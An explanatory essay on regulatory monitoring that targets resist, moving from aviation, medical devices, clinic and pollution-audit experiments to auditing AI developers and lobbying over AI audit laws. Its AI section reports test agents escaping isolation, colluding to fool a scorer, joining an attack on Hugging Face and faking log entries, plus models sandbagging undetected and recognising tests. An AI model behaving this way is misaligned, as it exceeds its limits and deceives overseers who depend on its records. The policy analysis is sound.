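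Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head at the time of the second crash, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to take over all the delegated work. He also pointed out in *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell* that the United States had delegated some of this work since the 1920s. Flying has become much safer since then, so delegation can coexist with good safety.

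But a shortage of staff does not explain why the company should choose the people who act for the regulator, or why the regulator should have to justify keeping a task. Even with more staff, the FAA might not have learned of the change to MCAS unless it had asked about it or Boeing had disclosed it. Managers' attitudes also affect whether problems reach anyone who can act on them. *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*, by POGO, a campaign group that monitors the government, cites a study by Stan Sorscher in which he found that managers on Boeing's 777 programme demanded bad news early, while those on the 787 discouraged it.

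The other defence of delegation is that central approval is slow, and patients can die during the delay. Suppose a review takes three years and catches every dangerous device. If a good device would save 100 lives a year, delaying it loses 300 lives. If a dangerous one would kill 200 people a year for three years before anyone noticed, blocking it saves 600. The review then saves more lives than it loses only if more than a third of devices are dangerous. A faster review, or one that covers only the riskiest devices, would save lives overall even if far fewer devices were dangerous.

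Data on the harms and benefits of faster approval are scarce. ICIJ cites a 2016 study in the medical journal BMJ of 206 devices that both Europe and the United States approved. Those that Europe approved first had a rate of safety alerts and recalls nearly three times that of the rest. This contradicts the claim that faster approval carried no extra risk, though manufacturers may have taken their more experimental devices to Europe first. The comparison also leaves out patients who died waiting for a good device.

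Europe's backlogs after 2017 arose at private notified bodies, so they are weak evidence that a central agency would be slower. Thorough checks take time and scarce expertise whether the reviewers work for a private body or a central agency.

A regulator can also use private experts without letting the company choose and pay them. It could assign a notified body to each manufacturer and collect the fee itself, much as Franken's board would have assigned credit-rating agencies. Willmott wanted to end direct payments from manufacturers to notified bodies, but told ICIJ that this was "not politically achievable".

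## What do field experiments show about monitoring that its targets resist?

Case histories rarely show what would have happened without the opposition or with a different monitoring design. For example, Europe never had a regulator assign and pay its notified bodies, so nobody knows whether that would have kept the faulty hip implants off the market.

In a field experiment, researchers use a lottery to decide which clinics or factories come under a new monitoring system. The two groups should then be alike on average, including in how much they dislike inspection, so a large difference between them later is probably due to the system. But because the lottery usually doesn't determine who resists, researchers still have to rely on records and interviews to find out why a system failed.

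### Nurses who were excused from work

A survey in 2002 and 2003 found that small government clinics in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan were closed 56 per cent of the time, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster tested a remedy with the district's health administration and a local charity, Seva Mandir (*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, 2008).

The study covered 72 clinics with one nurse and 28 with two. The charity monitored 33 randomly chosen single-nurse clinics on Mondays. In 16 of the two-nurse clinics, it monitored the second nurse three days a week. Monitored nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a locked time clock. A nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and faced suspension if she did so again in another month. The charity collected the records, but government officials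 decided which absences to excuse and paid the salaries.

Researchers measured attendance through unannounced visits. From May to October 2006, they found the nurse present on 59 per cent of Monday visits to monitored single-nurse clinics and 30 per cent of those to the comparison clinics. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 per cent in both groups. By July 2007, attendance at the monitored clinics had fallen to about 25 per cent, lower than at the comparison clinics. The researchers made few early visits to the comparison clinics, so the size of the early gain is uncertain, but the later decline is clear.

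The official records showed no matching rise in absences. Instead, nurses had more "exempt days", when they were supposedly at a meeting or doing health work elsewhere, and these counted as attendance. For example, a nurse who comes to work on one of four monitored Mondays has missed three quarters of her days and should lose pay. If her supervisors accept that she was on field duty for two of the other three, her recorded absence falls to a quarter and she keeps her full salary.

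Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that the number of official meetings had not increased. The growth was in field activities such as surveys, which nobody could verify. Nurses also reported more broken time clocks, some of which looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall.

The researchers suggest that health officials undermined their own scheme because they could hardly refuse the head of the district, who had wanted it, but then had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Granting exemptions would have let them satisfy the nurses without openly defying their superior. This remains an interpretation, because the officials would not share their own lists of exempt days.

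Patients put little pressure on the officials. Patient numbers did not rise even while the nurses were coming to work, perhaps because most people had already turned to private doctors and traditional healers. Villagers who wanted better attendance also had to persuade a state legislator who represented many other villages.

### Doctors whom the government could not afford to lose

Karnataka's government designed a scheme to monitor health workers' attendance, raised the money for it and planned to extend it across the state. In *The devil is in the details*, Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017) studied the trial in 322 primary health centres, 140 of which were chosen by lottery to receive fingerprint readers. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital.

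In unannounced visits during 2011 and 2012, nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians were present 40 per cent of the time at the comparison centres and about 47 per cent at the centres with readers. Doctors were present 31 per cent of the time at the comparison centres, and the readers made no detectable difference to their attendance.

The government now had much better evidence of absence but never used it to deduct leave. A deduction required written notices, time for the employee to reply and the approval of a director outside the department that ran the scheme. Local supervisors approved almost every request for an exemption. Some told the researchers they expected doctors to come to work only about 16 days a month, though the official working week was seven days.

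State officials also worried that doctors would leave for private practice. One in five centres already had a vacancy for a doctor, and staff at the monitored centres were less satisfied with several aspects of their jobs. Like the credit-rating agencies in 2010, the doctors could withhold a service that the government needed, so they did not need to strike or lobby to gain this leniency.

The scheme did some good even without penalties. Nurses and other staff came to work more often, perhaps because they cared more than doctors about being seen as delinquent. The share of babies born underweight was 4.6 percentage points lower near the monitored centres, though this estimate relies on mothers' reports of birth weight and is only weakly significant. But women there paid more to give birth and knew less about the state benefits they were owed. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made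 up for the stricter attendance checks by taking more from patients.

When the researchers presented their results, senior officials said they were unable and unwilling to enforce the penalties. The state ended the programme. J-PAL, the research organisation that Dhaliwal directs, reports in *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* that this saved taxpayers millions of dollars.

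### Doctors with political protection

In Pakistan's Punjab province, the government gave its clinic inspectors a smartphone system that recorded their visits. *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of it across 297 political constituencies, in a health system that served 100 million people. Inspections rose by 76 per cent, but doctors' attendance did not always rise.

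Callen and colleagues found that politicians routinely interfered when officials tried to discipline doctors whom inspectors had reported absent. One explanation is patronage, in which a politician rewards supporters with government jobs that require little work. *The Political Economy of Health Worker Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the research, reported that doctors who personally knew their local member of parliament were present at an average of 0.73 of three unannounced visits, compared with 1.31 for doctors without such a connection.

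Doctors' connections to politicians were not randomly assigned, and a doctor who plans to skip work has more reason to befriend a politician. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the absence the connections caused.

In a second experiment, the researchers made doctors' absences more prominent in the inspection reports sent to senior officials, and attendance afterwards improved. Both this change and the smartphone system worked better in constituencies with competitive elections. Perhaps politicians who might lose the next election have more reason to worry about patients and less freedom to protect a friend. These results fit Culpepper's view that organised insiders do best when few people pay attention, although here the attention came from senior officials rather than the public.

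### The same contract from a charity and a government

The experiments in India and Pakistan could not show whether a more determined organisation would have done better with the same scheme. A trial in Kenya comes closer to showing this. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied the hiring of extra teachers for government primary schools. The teachers received fixed-term contracts, which give employers more control than permanent posts because employers can choose not to renew them. An international charity offered the contracts to some teachers, and the government, which faced opposition from the teachers' union, offered identical ones to others.

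Pupils' test scores rose significantly under the charity's contracts but not under the government's. Measurable differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier paper by Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, described the trial as covering every Kenyan province. It attributed the government's failure to practical constraints and to political forces that the programme set off as it grew.

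The union's opposition plausibly explains part of the failure, but a government also differs from a charity in its staff, its procedures and the number of schools it runs. The trial therefore shows that a reform can fail when a government takes it over, but not how much the union contributed. It also suggests that a small pilot run by committed outsiders may be a poor guide to what the same rule will do nationally.

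### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the clinics, somebody usually recorded the absences, but officials then failed to act. In the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, private auditors were giving the pollution regulator false information. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked would change what they reported.

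The Gujarat High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996, after ordinary inspections had failed to control pollution. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water, and send a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court's safeguards included a rule that an auditor could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and another that it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

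Judging by the prices, many auditors seemed not to be doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. The board thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

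The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. Just under half of them, chosen by lottery, came under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
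3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

To set the accuracy payments, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the repeat readings varied. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings exactly would score zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

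Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare how honest the auditors were in the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Amount by which auditors overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

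"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had apparently invented readings that would meet the limit without looking suspiciously low. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though some auditors still understated their readings slightly.

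### Why the auditors changed their reports

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the difference came from the terms of the work, not from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Under the new system a plant could not dismiss its auditor, so auditors no longer risked losing their fee by reporting honestly. The repeat checks also made false reports much more likely to be exposed. If an auditor falsified reports on ten plants, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of a repeat check, the chance of at least one check was 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

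The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors receive higher fees but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and accept a bribe as well. If the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work, even with some checks. The accuracy payments probably had a separate effect, because reported pollution under the new system rose sharply when they began. But this evidence is weaker, since the researchers did not assign the payments at random.

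### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

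The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them started far above the limits. This matched the board's pattern of penalties, which made honest reports riskiest for the worst polluters. The board threatened to close plants, or cut off their electricity, in over 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

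Better information achieved more in Gujarat than in Karnataka partly because Gujarat's pollution board regularly punished plants when it had evidence it trusted, whereas Karnataka's officials had reliable evidence but did not want to punish doctors. Changing who picks and pays auditors can lead them to report more honestly, but it doesn't compel an unwilling regulator to act on their reports.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive.

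### Where the results may not apply

The Gujarat plants were small or medium-sized, with reported investment of less than about $2 million each. They had challenged the audits in court, but a large company can also lobby a national legislature, pay for its own experts or threaten to move its investment elsewhere. The officials in Rajasthan and Karnataka gave way to their own staff, so their conduct is only indirect evidence of how a regulator would respond to a powerful company.

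The repeat checks also depended on something simple to measure. The law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and technicians who test the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results. But competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a company's accounts are fair or its safety precautions adequate, so a regulator that paid them by how closely they agreed would discourage independent judgement. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where it takes time to learn a client's business.

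The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the staff who repeated the readings might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Rajasthan's scheme looked successful for its first six months.

The researchers also avoided much of the political fight that a permanent system might face. The regulator cooperated, and the researchers raised the money for the auditors' fees themselves, so the plants under the new system did not pay for their audits. To keep the system, a government would need lasting funding, most obviously from a charge on the plants, which would give the plants a new reason to oppose it.

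## What would an audit of an AI developer check, and why can outsiders not look for themselves?

In Gujarat, a technician who doubted an auditor's reading could measure the same chimney again. An outsider usually can't check an AI developer's claims this way, because the developer holds the records and the unreleased models, and even its own engineers can't fully explain why a model acts as it does.

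### Who can see what

Under an audit rule, the public relies on a legislature, the legislature on a regulator, the regulator on an auditor, and the auditor on the developer, which has to understand its own model. Each party sees only part of what the next one does.

Few voters can tell whether a technical amendment has made a bill useless, even if they read the bill and find out how their representatives voted. Legislators can count the reports that reach a regulator, but they can't easily tell whether its staff read them. Gujarat's pollution board, for example, barely reviewed the audits it received.

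The regulator sees the auditor's conclusions and whatever evidence comes with them. It needs its own experts to judge whether the auditor missed something, and such experts are scarce. In an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. She adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

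An auditor can examine only the systems and records it knows about, and a developer may be running a powerful model internally without announcing it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give outsiders access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

The last link differs from the others because nobody is withholding anything. Engineers train a language model on enormous amounts of data instead of writing the rules by which it answers questions. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Engineers can look up every weight and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

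Researchers have matched some patterns inside models to recognisable concepts. But Casper, Ezell and colleagues acknowledged in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that nobody had worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly. They also noted that a language model's explanation of its own decision tends not to match how it reached that decision.

An AI developer whose model deletes a customer's files may need weeks of experiments to find out why, even with a complete log of what the model did. This is harder than explaining a company payment, where a finance director can find the invoice and ask whoever approved it.

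### What a pass would prove

An auditor could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether the framework is good enough, or what the developer's models can do and how they behave. Each check needs different evidence, and passing it would prove something different.

Suppose a framework commits a developer to testing each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to holding back any model that scores above a threshold. In a compliance audit, the auditor would ask for the test results, the release checklist and the record of who approved the release, and would interview the people involved. A pass would show that the developer ran the tests and respected the threshold, but the threshold could still be far too high. Illinois's new law requires an audit largely of this kind.

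To judge whether the framework is adequate, the auditor needs to know how someone might misuse the model, how much its help would matter and what other developers do. A pass would mean that competent people thought the framework would keep the risk acceptably low if the developer followed it. How much risk is acceptable is partly a political question, so technical expertise alone can't settle it. Outsiders have trouble checking the reasoning because, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators don't typically publish detailed accounts of how they think harm could occur.

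For the third kind of audit, the auditor needs the model itself, preferably in several versions, including one without its safety filters. A pass would mean that the testers failed to produce dangerous behaviour with the methods and time they had. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who finds no evidence after three weeks that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A more skilled attacker with more time might still succeed.

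The result can also go out of date quickly, because the developer may change a filter or add a tool the day after the audit. If the developer protects its weights badly, a thief could run a copy of the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

### How much access an auditor needs

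Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries to the system and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's records, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

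One argument is that querying a model can reveal a fault but can't show that there are none. If a model gives acceptable answers to n randomly chosen queries, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 acceptable answers, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a model that handles a million such queries daily. This bound also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, whereas an attacker will search for unusual ones.

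An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a query push the model towards a harmful answer. This method can find strings of apparent gibberish that defeat the safeguards and a human tester would be very unlikely to try. The auditor can also train the model on a small number of harmful examples. In several studies, this brought back abilities that safety training had only hidden, and an auditor limited to queries might have recorded those abilities as absent. The developer's records show which tests it has already run and where it took shortcuts.

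*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should at least query the system, because querying works the same way whatever is inside it, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful, so the dispute is about when an auditor needs deeper access.

Casper and colleagues report that Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, while the AI Act was being drafted, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. The researchers call this claim unsubstantiated. Developers do have a legitimate worry that leaked weights could help criminals as well as competitors. To address it, the paper proposes letting auditors work on the developer's premises or run their analyses remotely on a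 model they can't copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, which are at least as sensitive.

Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users at the end of 2025. They propose four levels of assurance so that readers of an audit know how far they can rely on it.

| Level | Access and duration | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
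|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, decision records and interviews across the company, over months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs |
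| 3. High | All models, and any process or decision, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best anyone had done so far and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible without more research. At levels 1 and 2, auditors generally have to assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them.

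The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that fees give a large developer little reason to resist. The Californian bill's heavier duties began at $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of that. Disclosure and delay probably matter more to a company of that size.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that can take actions such as running programs, could break into software. A set of tests called ExploitGym gave each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent had to use to obtain a hidden piece of data. The test designers estimated that this was impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

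OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, where they worked together on fooling the automated scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find clues about how the scorer worked.

OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

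The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and reconstructed how the agents divided up the work. They also found that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. METR found only small, obvious fakes, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

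Much of this depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide more data. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, which led them to substantially revise their account. An auditor who received only the first set would have drawn conclusions from the company's own selection.

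OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so the team could not question it. The seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had itself called for investigations into the causes of such behaviour, which it said could take weeks or months.

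Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the text said otherwise. It stood by its findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement in drafting. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation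 Safety Board has after an American air crash.

The incident supports the case for auditing whole companies. OpenAI told METR that the main model was never intended for release, so an auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products would not have examined it.

### Models that recognise tests

METR could work out the agents' motives because the agents had written them down, often bluntly. Developers also monitor this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour, but it has recently become less reliable as evidence.

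OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, calls the change in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

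OpenAI's Astra model does some of its reasoning without words, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). OpenAI researchers objected that such reports caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. A newer model may therefore behave better but give auditors less evidence of why.

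A related weakness of test results is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model showed this awareness in its written output significantly more than earlier models had. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not say so in its output.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how safe it is in use. This weakens the argument that querying a system shows how it behaves in practice. Nobody has shown how large the effect is. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that it was not yet distorting the results much, but expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated the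 problem in a later model. It also objects that the AI models used as evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they were evaluating and might share its assumptions. The critique says these problems do not show that the model is unsafe, only that some of the verdicts are too confident.

Deeper access may help auditors detect deliberate underperformance. At Brundage and colleagues' second level, they would look for it using information from inside the model. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that auditing needs methods beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

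### What accountants have that AI auditors lack

A company's accounts use money as a common unit, follow detailed published standards and are based on records that other people also hold. If a company claims to have $10 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank. Bookkeepers enter each transaction twice, which helps reveal errors because many of them leave totals that do not balance.

AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement. One developer may report that its model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks, but another may use easier tasks or allow more time, so the two scores can't be compared. Brundage and colleagues describe standards for assessing AI as at an early stage, though developing quickly. The law firm Cooley points out that companies will have to give evidence for complex judgements about model safety and catastrophic risk, which traditional compliance exercises don't require.

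The records are also weaker. A developer writes its own logs, and some agents under test at OpenAI altered their logs. The closest equivalent to a bank statement may be a count of computing power. An auditor who knew how many chips a developer had, and how heavily it had used them, could check whether the training runs it disclosed accounted for all the computing power used. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower levels to accept the developer's figures without verifying them.

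These are differences of degree, since accountants also make judgements, for example about how many of a bank's borrowers will default. Enron's auditor had a common unit of measurement in the dollar, accounting standards and the company's records, but still approved misleading accounts. Financial auditors may refuse to give a clean opinion when they can't get the evidence they need, and AI auditors could easily copy this practice. Brundage and colleagues want them to draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

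### What auditors can check now

An auditor can check what an AI developer did without understanding the inside of a model. The auditor can find out whether the promised tests took place before a release, who approved an exception, who can copy the weights and how quickly staff reported an incident. Opponents of compulsory audits could argue that they are premature because nobody can yet measure what matters most. This is a strong argument against making an auditor certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against checking the company's conduct.

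An auditor can also repeat a random sample of the developer's own tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues include this in their second level, which they thought would be feasible by mid-2026. A model's answers can vary between runs, so small differences would not prove dishonesty, but a developer that had reported only its best results would have trouble hiding it.

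Incidents may be the most promising place for an audit to start. In six days, METR's team produced a detailed account of what more than a thousand agents had done, though it could not say what in their training had led them to do it. OpenAI researchers also told the team that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If staff had noticed and logged this at the time, an auditor reviewing the incident records in June could have asked whether the agents in the coming tests would be isolated.

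Such checks depend on good records. OpenAI's transcripts did not show when each action took place, so METR's team had to estimate the times. Legislators could require developers to keep fuller logs without waiting for agreement on how to measure a model's safety.

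## Who supports and who opposes AI audit rules, and what does each stand to gain?

In May 2026, Illinois legislators voted to require yearly external audits of large AI developers. Five technology trade associations objected, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to hire the auditors, supported the bill. The AI industry is split over audits, as the large accounting firms were when Arthur Levitt first proposed restricting their consulting.

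### Where each group stands

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Anthropic's head of state government relations welcomed its "enforceable accountability". OpenAI later praised the audits in a Daily Herald opinion piece as the area where Illinois had gone further than most states.

Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately respond to a journalist's request for comment, according to a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quoted. But Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are partners of Chamber of Progress, one of the bill's opponents (WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). A company may not agree with everything its association writes, and NetChoice, another opponent, notes on its letters that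 its members may hold different views. Still, an association is useful to a company that dislikes a rule but would rather not oppose it publicly.

The table sets out each group's position and its most obvious interests, which may not be its motives.

| Group | Position on the Illinois audits | What it could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) | Against, mostly as premature | Without audits, affected members avoid fees, disclosure and possible penalties |
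| OpenAI and Anthropic | For | They pay for audits, but may gain customers' trust, influence over the terms and an advantage over less prepared rivals |
| Google, Meta and xAI | No comment when the House voted | They pay for audits, and could gain the same trust by passing |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Funds a campaign against state AI laws in general | Its investments may be worth more if AI companies face fewer rules |
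| Campaign groups such as Encode | For | Progress towards their stated aims, and a stronger case to donors |
| Firms that test or audit AI | Often for | New business |

The table simplifies OpenAI's position. The company has endorsed the audits, but its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to the campaign that Andreessen Horowitz also funds. Encode's Nathan Calvin, who has often criticised OpenAI, told Politico he was "pleasantly surprised" by the endorsement (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, 2026).

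### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $2.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, $3.2 million in the second and $3.6 million in the third. The second-quarter figure is from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports half-year totals of $2.22 million for OpenAI and $3.53 million for Anthropic, and the first-quarter figure is their sum minus the second-quarter figure.

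Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

These totals are uncertain. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million. The three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which attributes the gap to differences in accounting.

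Most of this money probably had little to do with audits. Anthropic's third-quarter filing covered children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres, while OpenAI's covered copyright and antitrust protection for companies that share information (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026)). OpenAI also lobbied on how the government should assess and oversee frontier models, which is closer to the issue of audits. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a topic listed in a filing does not show whether the company supported or opposed a particular clause, or whether it got what it wanted. Federal filings also leave out lobbying of state legislatures, where most of the disputes over audits have taken place.

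### Election spending

Much larger sums went into the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation in place of state laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the group's donors include Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Meta set up two super PACs to support AI-friendly candidates in state elections.

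Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, started a rival network called Public First, which favours stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a related non-profit, on condition that the money isn't spent on elections. So the best-funded campaign for AI regulation also depends partly on an AI developer and its staff.

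Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, which is inconsistent with these figures. The networks' donors put more into the election than these totals show. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

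The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's AI safety law, which lost its audit requirement in negotiations. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million in his support, by NDTV Profit's figures, and he lost anyway. (Sledge calculated a slightly lower total for the two sides, $21.3 million, from federal records.)

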